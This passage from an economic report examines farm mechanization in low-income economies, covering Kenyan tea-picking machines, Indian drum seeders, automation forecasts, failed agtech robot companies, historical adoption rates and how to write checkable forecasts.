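Telangana is the better guide to places like Zonmon, where farmers hire many workers for transplanting. In places like Pelebina, where families do the work, a machine would mainly save unpaid time, as it did for the Karnataka families. Saving that time can matter a great deal, because transplanters crouch in mud for hours, exposed to snakes and water-borne disease. Studies that Brownstone cites found that Indian wives would pay more than their husbands for drum seeders and transplanting machines.

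Falling wages also slow further mechanization, because they bring pay closer to the break-even wage. In Brownstone's model, if a public works scheme absorbed half the lost jobs, wages would fall by 5.5% instead of 6.3%, and farmers would sow 30% more land by seeder. If women could move more easily into other work, the share of land sown by seeder would reach 9.1% instead of 3.4%. The model rests on one season's data, but it suggests that governments can help workers and help farmers mechanize at the same time.

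### Kenya's tea pickers

The clearest case of large-scale displacement in African farming is tea harvesting on the big estates around Kericho, in western Kenya, where workers guide machines that cut the top of the bush. These machines don't use AI. Bolton's *Kenya planters prevail as court permits mechanization* reports that one machine with a single operator harvests as much as 20 pickers, while The Fuller Project's *Women workers at high risk from automation* puts the figure at more than 100. The two sources may be describing different types of machine.

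A local government task force in Kenya found that picking tea cost about 4 shillings (3 cents) a kilogram by machine and 15.32 shillings (11 cents) by hand, according to Semafor's *Kenya’s tea pickers are destroying the machines replacing them* (2023). Pickers' pay would have to fall by nearly three-quarters for hand picking to cost as little as machine picking. Growers valued nine machines at $1.2 million, or about $133,000 each. If each machine replaces 100 workers, that is about $1,330 per worker, a little under the $1,500 a buyer could afford for a robot that replaces one worker earning $3 a day.

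A member of the task force told Semafor that Kericho county had lost 30,000 jobs to machines in ten years. The plantation workers' union says that 30,000 women lost their jobs in five years. Neither figure comes from a published count, but the union's figures are at least consistent with each other. The union says that women make up 60% of the industry's 75,000 workers, down from about 75% in 2017. If 30,000 women have lost their jobs since then, the number of women employed would have fallen from about 75,000 to 45,000, while the number of men would have risen from about 25,000 to 30,000.

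That pattern matches one of the union's complaints. Its agreement with the estates provided for pickers to stay on as machine operators, but labour leaders told the Fuller Project that the companies had refused to do this. Pickers who kept their jobs could lose income too. Roselyne Wasike's pay fell from $150 a month to $80 as machines took over more of the harvest. Rose Nyunja lost her job in 2020 after 26 years and had an hour to move out of her staff housing.

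The union had first tried the courts, suing Unilever in 2010 to have the machines withdrawn. It lost about ten years later, when the High Court ruled that the company was entitled to adopt new technology (Nation's *Tea pickers lose battle to machines*). In 2022, attackers burned ten machines on an estate owned by Ekaterra, formerly Unilever's tea business, and police arrested three people (Nation's *Three arrested for torching 10 tea plucking machines in Kericho*). In May 2023, protesters burned nine more, and one to three people died, depending on the report. Ekaterra stopped work for two weeks, which left more than 16,000 employees idle.

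The task force had already proposed that machines harvest no more than 60% of the tea. *Tea companies have agreed to slow mechanization after Kenya protests* (Olingo, 2024) reports that by April 2024 the union had won a limit of 65%, when machines were harvesting about 70%. Two of the largest companies, Lipton and Browns, said they would comply. Cutting the machines' share from 70% to 65% would raise the amount picked by hand by a sixth. The union planned to ask for a 50% limit in the next talks.

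The agreement did not protect permanent jobs for long. Browns, a Sri Lankan company that had taken over estates from Ekaterra and another multinational, planned to lay off more than 2,000 workers in 2025, according to Business Daily's *Uproar as Sri Lanka’s Browns plans layoff of 2,000 workers*. On 19 September it invited permanent staff to apply for voluntary retirement or separation within two days, offering a month's pay for each year of service, other benefits and a one-way bus fare. The union said that at least 3,000 of the company's 10,000 workers had already been forced out and that contractors would take over their work (Tanui, 2025, *Tea Workers in Kericho, Bomet and Nandi reject Browns Tea Plantation outsourcing*). A limit on machines doesn't prevent such job losses, because contractors' workers can pick tea by hand for lower pay and without sick leave.

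People who never picked tea have also lost out. The Standard's *Shrinking towns as tea-picking machines take up manual jobs* describes workers leaving estates in neighbouring Nandi County, where many small businesses had depended on them. Education News' *Schools shut, families displaced* reports that schools have closed for lack of pupils.

Kenya is a lower-middle-income economy, but its case applies unusually well to low-income Malawi, which also has large tea estates. If the machine costs the same to run there, hand picking would be as cheap only if Malawian pickers earned about a quarter of the Kericho rate. Few other farm workers in low-income economies are as likely to be replaced, because most work for families with a hectare or two, too little land to make full use of a $133,000 machine.

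### What employers mean by a labour shortage

Robots that fill a labour shortage won't put anyone out of work if the shortage exists because workers are leaving for better jobs, but they will if employers just can't find enough people at the wage they want to pay. Supporters of farm robots often cite a shortage as the reason nobody will lose work. Brownstone constantly heard about a "labor shortage" from village leaders in Telangana, who expected drum seeders to do no harm for that reason. He comments that farmers meant a shortage at the current wage. When the seeders arrived, transplanters lost both days of work and pay.

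Two facts help to separate these meanings: whether pay has been rising, and where workers go when a machine replaces them.

Japan, Korea and China are hopeful examples of farm mechanization. People left farms for factories and towns, farm wages rose for years, and machines took over work that fewer people wanted to do. Someone who gave up transplanting rice in Korea in the 1980s had a good chance of finding a better-paid job.

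Tea pickers in Kericho, Kenya, lost out as machines spread. Their incomes fell, and many of those who lost their jobs ended up selling vegetables on the street, like the former picker Nyunja. The estates mechanised to cut costs, not because they struggled to recruit. The Standard's *How tea pickers are absorbing climate losses before markets notice* reports that unemployment in rural Kenya is so high that people keep picking tea even as their earnings fall.

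Some of Kenya's small tea farmers are also buying plucking machines, but partly because of labour shortages, according to Food Business MEA's *Tea farmers in Kenya embrace mechanized plucking to reduce costs, boost earnings*. Near Mount Kenya, pickers earn as little as 13 shillings a kilogram in some areas and 17 in Meru, as Ndung'u reports in *How East African tea-picking labour rescued Mt Kenya*. A farmer in one district can be short of pickers while people in another are looking for work, especially when the difference in pay won't cover the cost of moving.

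The US government created a real labor shortage when it ended the bracero program for Mexican guest workers, and growers bought machines instead of raising pay enough to attract replacements. Punjab's rice farmers were short of workers to transplant seedlings in 2020 because the lockdown had sent migrants home, and most farmers went back to transplanting when the migrants returned.

Telangana fits this pattern only partly. Real wages for transplanting rose by nearly 45% there over ten years, but the main reason seems to be that irrigation spread and farmers planted far more rice, which increased the demand for workers to transplant it. Women were not leaving for better work. The shortage of workers also lasted only a few weeks a year. Weeding, which the same women do in the same fields at less urgent times, paid about the same on a typical day but had far fewer days of very high pay.

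Malawi and Benin are closest to this last case, with lower wages. Families there are short of workers in the weeks after the rains begin, but many have time to spare later. Pay of around $2 a day suggests there is no general shortage of workers. A machine could help a family plant on time in those few weeks, but that is also when neighbours with little land can most easily find paid work.

### When the machine is in another country

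Workers can also lose out when robots make a crop cheaper to grow abroad. The crop's price then falls, and people who grow it by hand earn less or lose their customers. No farm robot yet harvests enough of any crop to have had this effect, so the evidence has to come from older machines.

Cotton is the best example. Based on the costs given earlier, picking a kilogram by hand costs about 28 cents in Xinjiang and 6.5 cents in West Africa. Machines have cut Xinjiang's cost to about 7 cents, removing nearly all of the large advantage in picking that low wages gave West African growers.

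West Africa still exports cotton, even though American growers had mechanized their picking by about 1970. Mali and Benin greatly expanded their crops in the decades that followed. Picking is only one cost among many, and families who do it themselves can keep growing cotton at prices that would bankrupt a farm that pays wages. The harm from mechanization abroad is more likely to be low earnings than a sudden loss of jobs.

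Tea may be more vulnerable. A machine in Kericho saves 8 cents per kilogram of leaf, and it takes roughly four and a half kilograms of leaf to make a kilogram of tea. That is a saving of about 36 cents on a kilogram of tea that sells for a little over $2. Buyers can switch between Kenya, India, China and Sri Lanka, so an estate that picks by hand can't easily charge more. An Ekaterra director told Semafor that machines were critical to keeping Kenyan tea competitive. Employers have an interest in saying so, but the size of the saving supports the claim. The machines most likely to hurt Malawian tea pickers may therefore be in Kenya rather than in a rich country.

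Most of the main export crops of low-income economies, such as coffee, cocoa and tea, hardly grow in rich countries. Farms using robots in California or the Netherlands would compete more directly with fruit and vegetable growers in Mexico, Morocco or Kenya, none of which is a low-income economy. Ethiopian and Ugandan coffee growers compete with machine-harvested farms in Brazil, but they still sell hand-picked coffee, partly because buyers pay more for carefully picked beans. Unlike Brazil's current machines, a robot that could pick only the ripe cherries, quickly and cheaply, would threaten that advantage.

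## How well have forecasts of farm automation done?

The best-known forecasts of automation are a poor guide to when farmers in low-income economies will use robots, because they estimate what machines could do without considering whether anyone would pay for them. How long earlier machines took to spread is a better guide, although this ranges from under ten years to more than sixty-five.

### Scoring jobs by what machines could do

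Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations and marked each 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took nine scores for each occupation from a US government database: three for dexterity and awkward working positions, two for originality and fine arts, and four for dealing with people, such as negotiating and caring. They fitted a statistical model to relate these scores to the 70 judgements, and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.

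To test the model, the researchers trained it on half of the judgements and had it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model could therefore reproduce the researchers' opinions, but the test couldn't show whether those opinions were right.

The model gave farm labourers an 87% probability of automation, people who grade and sort produce 41%, and farmers and farm managers 4.7%. The researchers did not include these three occupations in the 70 they judged themselves, so the model estimated their probabilities from their similarity to those 70. It compared jobs on nine characteristics, including originality and negotiation. Hoeing requires little of either, which makes it look easy to automate, but none of the nine measures mud, rain or the distance between fields. The model also gave hunters and trappers, who work outdoors too, a 77%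 probability, although the researchers had judged that machines could not replace them.

The model also rated field work as easier to automate than sorting, although rice mills had used optical sorters for decades and few robots were used in fields. But the Americans still sorting produce by hand in 2010 may have had the sorting jobs that were harder to automate, which would make the rating more reasonable.

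Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their method ignored wages, equipment prices and regulation, and that they had not tried to predict how many jobs would actually be lost. They suggested that the high-risk jobs could be automated in "perhaps a decade or two".

### Ethiopia at 85%

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied these American probabilities to about 40 other economies, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. Ethiopia had the highest share of jobs at risk. The bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said in a speech that automation could threaten 85% of jobs in Ethiopia, 77% in China and 69% in India, according to Devex's *What can developing countries do to prepare for the automation shift*.

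Ethiopia's result depends on whether smallholders count as farmers, who score 4.7%, or as farm labourers, who score 87%. About 69% of employed Ethiopians worked in agriculture in 2015. If all of them had scored 4.7%, the national figure would have been at most 34%, even if machines could do every other job in the country. The World Bank must therefore have given most Ethiopian farmers a score close to the labourers'. But smallholders do both jobs, since they hoe and also decide what to plant and when.

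The World Bank then lowered its estimates to allow for slow adoption, based on how long earlier technologies had taken to reach each country. The chart's heading also mentions lower wages, but its notes describe no separate adjustment for them, so wages count only to the extent that they delayed the earlier technologies. The World Bank expected disruption to arrive more slowly in poorer countries, and that forecast has held up better than the 85% figure.

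Still, the unadjusted figures were the ones that spread. *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, opens with an estimate that today's technology could automate 1.8 billion jobs, two-thirds of the developing world's labour force, before discussing whether it will. Ethiopia's score of 85% mostly measures how much work Ethiopians still do by hand. Many of the jobs at risk there have already disappeared in rich countries, according to Silicon Republic's *Developing countries left behind by automation, research suggests*.

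### What has happened to farm jobs since

Farm employment worldwide fell from 1 billion people in 2000 to 873 million in 2021, according to FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021. July 2023 update* (2023). Asia accounts for the fall. Opportimes, citing FAO figures, reports that the number of farm workers in Africa rose to 224 million by 2020. Africa's share of the world's farm workers rose from 16% in 2000 to 27% in 2022 (FAO's *Employment in agriculture, forestry and fishing by region*).

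In Ethiopia, agriculture's share of employment fell from 69.4% in 2015 to 66.6% in 2019, according to International Labour Organization estimates reproduced in the data sheet *Ethiopia*. The Policy Center for the New South cites a more recent figure of about 62%. The population grew by more than a quarter over the same period, so the number of farmers probably rose. In each year from 2020 to 2024, about 66% of Ethiopians aged 15 and over had work (FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for Ethiopia*), so there is no sign that machines have put people out of work on a large scale.

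Even the small decline in agriculture's share is uncertain. The World Bank's *Employment in Urban and Rural Ethiopia* puts almost three-quarters of the population in farming in 2019, well above the ILO's estimate for that year. The two figures differ by about as much as the share has fallen since 2015. According to Our World in Data, the ILO uses a model to fill gaps in national data and warns against using the filled-in values to compare countries.

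The 85% figure came with no date and described only what was technically possible, so none of this proves it wrong. A large fall in farm employment wouldn't have confirmed it either, since people also leave farming when they find better work in town.

### Newer scores measure something else

More recent indices reverse the ranking. The ILO and a Polish research institute estimated in 2025 that generative AI, which produces text and images, could affect one in four jobs worldwide (ILO, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*). The share is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones, according to a summary in Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. Clerical jobs are the most exposed, and only 3.3% of workers are in the most exposed group (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*).

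A World Bank team found the same pattern in 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. They scored how far AI could do each task, combined the scores by job, and matched the jobs to workers in labour surveys. Manual jobs scored low, so low-income countries did too, and poor access to electricity and the internet lowered their exposure further. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* stresses that an exposed worker may keep the job and become more productive.

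Low-income countries were at the top of one ranking and the bottom of another mainly because the two studies covered different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots. The ILO considered software that produces text and images, which can't do physical work such as weeding. A low score on the ILO index is therefore no evidence that robots won't automate hoeing.

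### What became of the robot companies

FarmWise, a Californian company founded in 2016, made one of the clearest promises. In an early profile, the AI chip maker NVIDIA wrote that FarmWise's automated weeders could do the work of ten people and run day and night. In March 2023, MIT News presented FarmWise's robots as an alternative for farmers who were short of workers and running out of effective herbicides. Two years later the company announced it was closing, as farmers cut spending on automation (Shalashnik, 2025, *FarmWise to close operations, exploring sale of its AI weeding technology*).

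FarmWise had raised $65 million. Its chief executive said that sales were growing too slowly to make the company profitable before its money ran out, according to AgFunderNews' *FarmWise AI-powered weeding tech ‘commercially ready’ despite company restructuring and wind down*. By the earlier formula, a robot that replaced ten Californian field workers for 200 days a year would be worth about $720,000 and should have been easy to sell. FarmWise's machines therefore probably did less work in practice or had too few days of work a year.

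The company had also changed its design. Its first machine, the Titan, drove itself, while its later Vulcan is an attachment that a tractor pulls. This suits California, where vegetable growers have tractors, but a Malawian family without one couldn't use it. The change suggests that weeding robots may come to depend more on ordinary mechanization as companies learn what sells.

Other companies ran into similar trouble:

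- Advanced Farm Technologies, which made apple-picking robots, sold its assets to the machinery maker CNH in 2025. The vegetable company Taylor Farms, an investor in FarmWise, bought FarmWise's assets (Western Growers' *A strong year of steady innovation meets harsh realities*).
- Guardian Agriculture, an American maker of large spraying drones, closed in August 2025 after failing to raise more money (Crowe, 2025, *Drone startup Guardian Agriculture shuts down*).
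- Small Robot Company, a British firm that began trading in 2017 and developed weeding and spot-spraying robots, went into liquidation (Farmers Guardian's *Small Robot Company ceases trading with Kroll appointed as liquidators*).
- Naïo, a French company whose Oz robot weeds small farms, ran into financial difficulties after FarmWise did, according to *Earthquake in the AgTech*, a post by someone who had left a large machinery maker to join it.

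A company's failure doesn't mean that its task can't be automated. Guardian closed while Chinese spraying drones were spreading across Asia, so it may have lost to cheaper machines. Start-ups often fail in any industry, and closures attract attention. A fair test would follow every promise made in one year, say 2018, but nobody seems to have done this.

Some companies have survived, including Carbon Robotics, which makes laser weeders in Seattle. Its machines have killed more than 15 billion weeds, according to the NVIDIA AI Podcast. That would equal 150,000 hectares weeded once at ten weeds per square metre, or 15,000 hectares at 100 weeds per square metre. By comparison, Malawi alone grows well over a million hectares of maize.

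### How long earlier machines took

The reference class below, a set of similar past cases, shows how many years passed from a machine's first sale in a place until it was in use on half of the farms or half of the area there. Most dates are approximate, and some could be off by five years.

| Machine and place | First sold | Reached half | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor, United States | About 1903 | About 1951, of farms | About 50 |
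| Two-wheel tractor, Bangladesh | 1970s | Before 2016, of farmers | Up to 45, but under 30 after cheap Chinese models arrived |
| Tractor, sub-Saharan Africa | Before 1960 | Not yet, about 10% of crop farmers | Over 65 |
| Combine, US wheat | 1880s | About 1938, of area | About 50 |
| Combine, Ethiopian wheat | Before 1995 | Not by 2015, when it was at most about a quarter of area | Over 20 |
| Rice transplanter, Japan | Late 1960s | Mid-1970s, of area | Under 10 |
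| Rice transplanter, China | 1960s | Between 2013 and 2025, of area | About 50 |
| Milking robot, Norway | About 2000 | About 2019, of milk | About 20 |
| Satellite steering, US maize | Late 1990s | Early 2010s, of area | About 15 |
| Spraying drone, Thailand | By 2019 | Not by 2023, when it was 30% of farmland | Over 4 |

Low-income economies have no published figures for spraying drones, and milking robots and satellite steering have hardly reached smallholders there.

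Averaging only the finished cases would give too low a figure, because the slowest are still running. The table also leaves out machines that failed everywhere. Both problems make new machines look faster than they are.

Of the finished cases, only the Japanese transplanter took less than ten years. Japan had rising wages, farmers with access to credit, and mat nurseries to supply the seedlings. Anyone forecasting that half of Malawi's maize farmers will use a weeding robot within five years of its going on sale would need to explain why it would spread faster than the transplanter did in Japan.

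Rapid AI progress could be part of a reason to expect faster adoption. But this table measures time from when farmers can already buy a working machine, and faster research would mostly shorten the years before that. It would shorten the later years only by making the machine cheaper or better.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The economist Zvi Griliches described this pattern in 1957 in a study of hybrid corn, the higher-yielding maize seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. He fitted each state's record to a logistic curve:

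share using it = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. Adoption reaches half of K in year m, and b sets how fast it rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ b years. Griliches estimated b at about 1.0 for Iowa and 0.5 for Alabama, so that rise took a little over four years in Iowa and nearly nine in Alabama.

Profit explained much of the difference in how fast farmers switched. They switched faster where hybrid seed added more bushels per acre and where they had more acres of corn to plant. Starting dates differed because seed companies had to breed different hybrids for different regions, and they went first to the places where they could sell most. Alabama's farmers started late partly because nobody had yet offered them suitable seed.

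Rural sociologists objected that farmers also learn from their neighbours, and that this alone can produce an S-shaped adoption curve. The two explanations are compatible, since neighbours have more to talk about when a new seed pays well. For robots, Griliches' starting date may matter most, because farmers in Malawi can't adopt a machine that nobody sells there.

The logistic curve is much less useful for prediction while adoption is still low. The share of Bangladesh's boro rice farmers using combines rose from 1% in 2018 to 20% in 2023. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 40% both fit those figures, but the first reaches about 47% in 2025 and the second 32%. Neither allows for the government cutting the subsidy.

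### Writing a forecast that can be checked

The forecast "Robots will transform African farming" is too vague to be proved wrong. A checkable forecast specifies the task, crop, country, share of area, date and the source that will be used to judge it. It should also give a probability, because few forecasts deserve complete confidence.

Here is an example for Rwanda, a low-income economy:

- **Task:** spraying by drone, at least once in the season
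- **Crop:** rice
- **Country:** Rwanda
- **Share:** at least 10% of the planted area
- **Date:** the season from September 2030 to February 2031
- **Source:** the national statistics institute's seasonal farm survey
- **Probability:** 30%

The wording "at least once" keeps repeat treatments from inflating the share. If the survey doesn't ask farmers how they sprayed, the forecast will need a second source chosen in advance, such as flight records from the aviation authority. Sellers' own counts shouldn't be used to judge the forecast, because sellers can make them up, as eFishery did with its feeders.

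The 30% forecast is based first on how little equipment the job needs. Rwanda plants very roughly 15,000 hectares of rice a season, so 10% is 1,500 hectares. If each drone covers 21 hectares a day, as a Rwandan operator reports, five drones could spray that area in about two weeks. Many of the country's rice growers also belong to cooperatives, which can book spraying for a whole valley at once. The forecast is not higher because drones save little labour, wages are low, and India's drone scheme is far behind schedule. Drones spread fast enough in Thailand to pass this test easily, but Thai farmers are far richer. These considerations don't produce an exact figure, and another forecaster could defend 15% or 45%.

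A simple way to score the forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If drones don't reach the 10% mark, a 30% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09. If they do, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judging a forecaster's skill would take dozens of such forecasts, across several tasks and countries, because a single result is weak evidence.

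### What to watch in the meantime

Surveys of farm area arrive late, often a year or more after the season. Some other figures should move earlier:

- **Hire fees per hectare, without a subsidy.** In Mali, a weeding robot has to match the roughly $23 that farmers spend on herbicide.
- **Unsubsidized sales, especially second machines.** An owner who buys another robot with the earnings from the first has seen the accounts.
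- **Farm wages in the busiest weeks, hectares per machine, days lost to repairs and the local price of herbicide.** All four affect whether hiring a robot is worthwhile.
- **Second-hand prices.** Buyers won't pay much for a three-year-old robot unless they expect it to keep working and know someone who can fix it.
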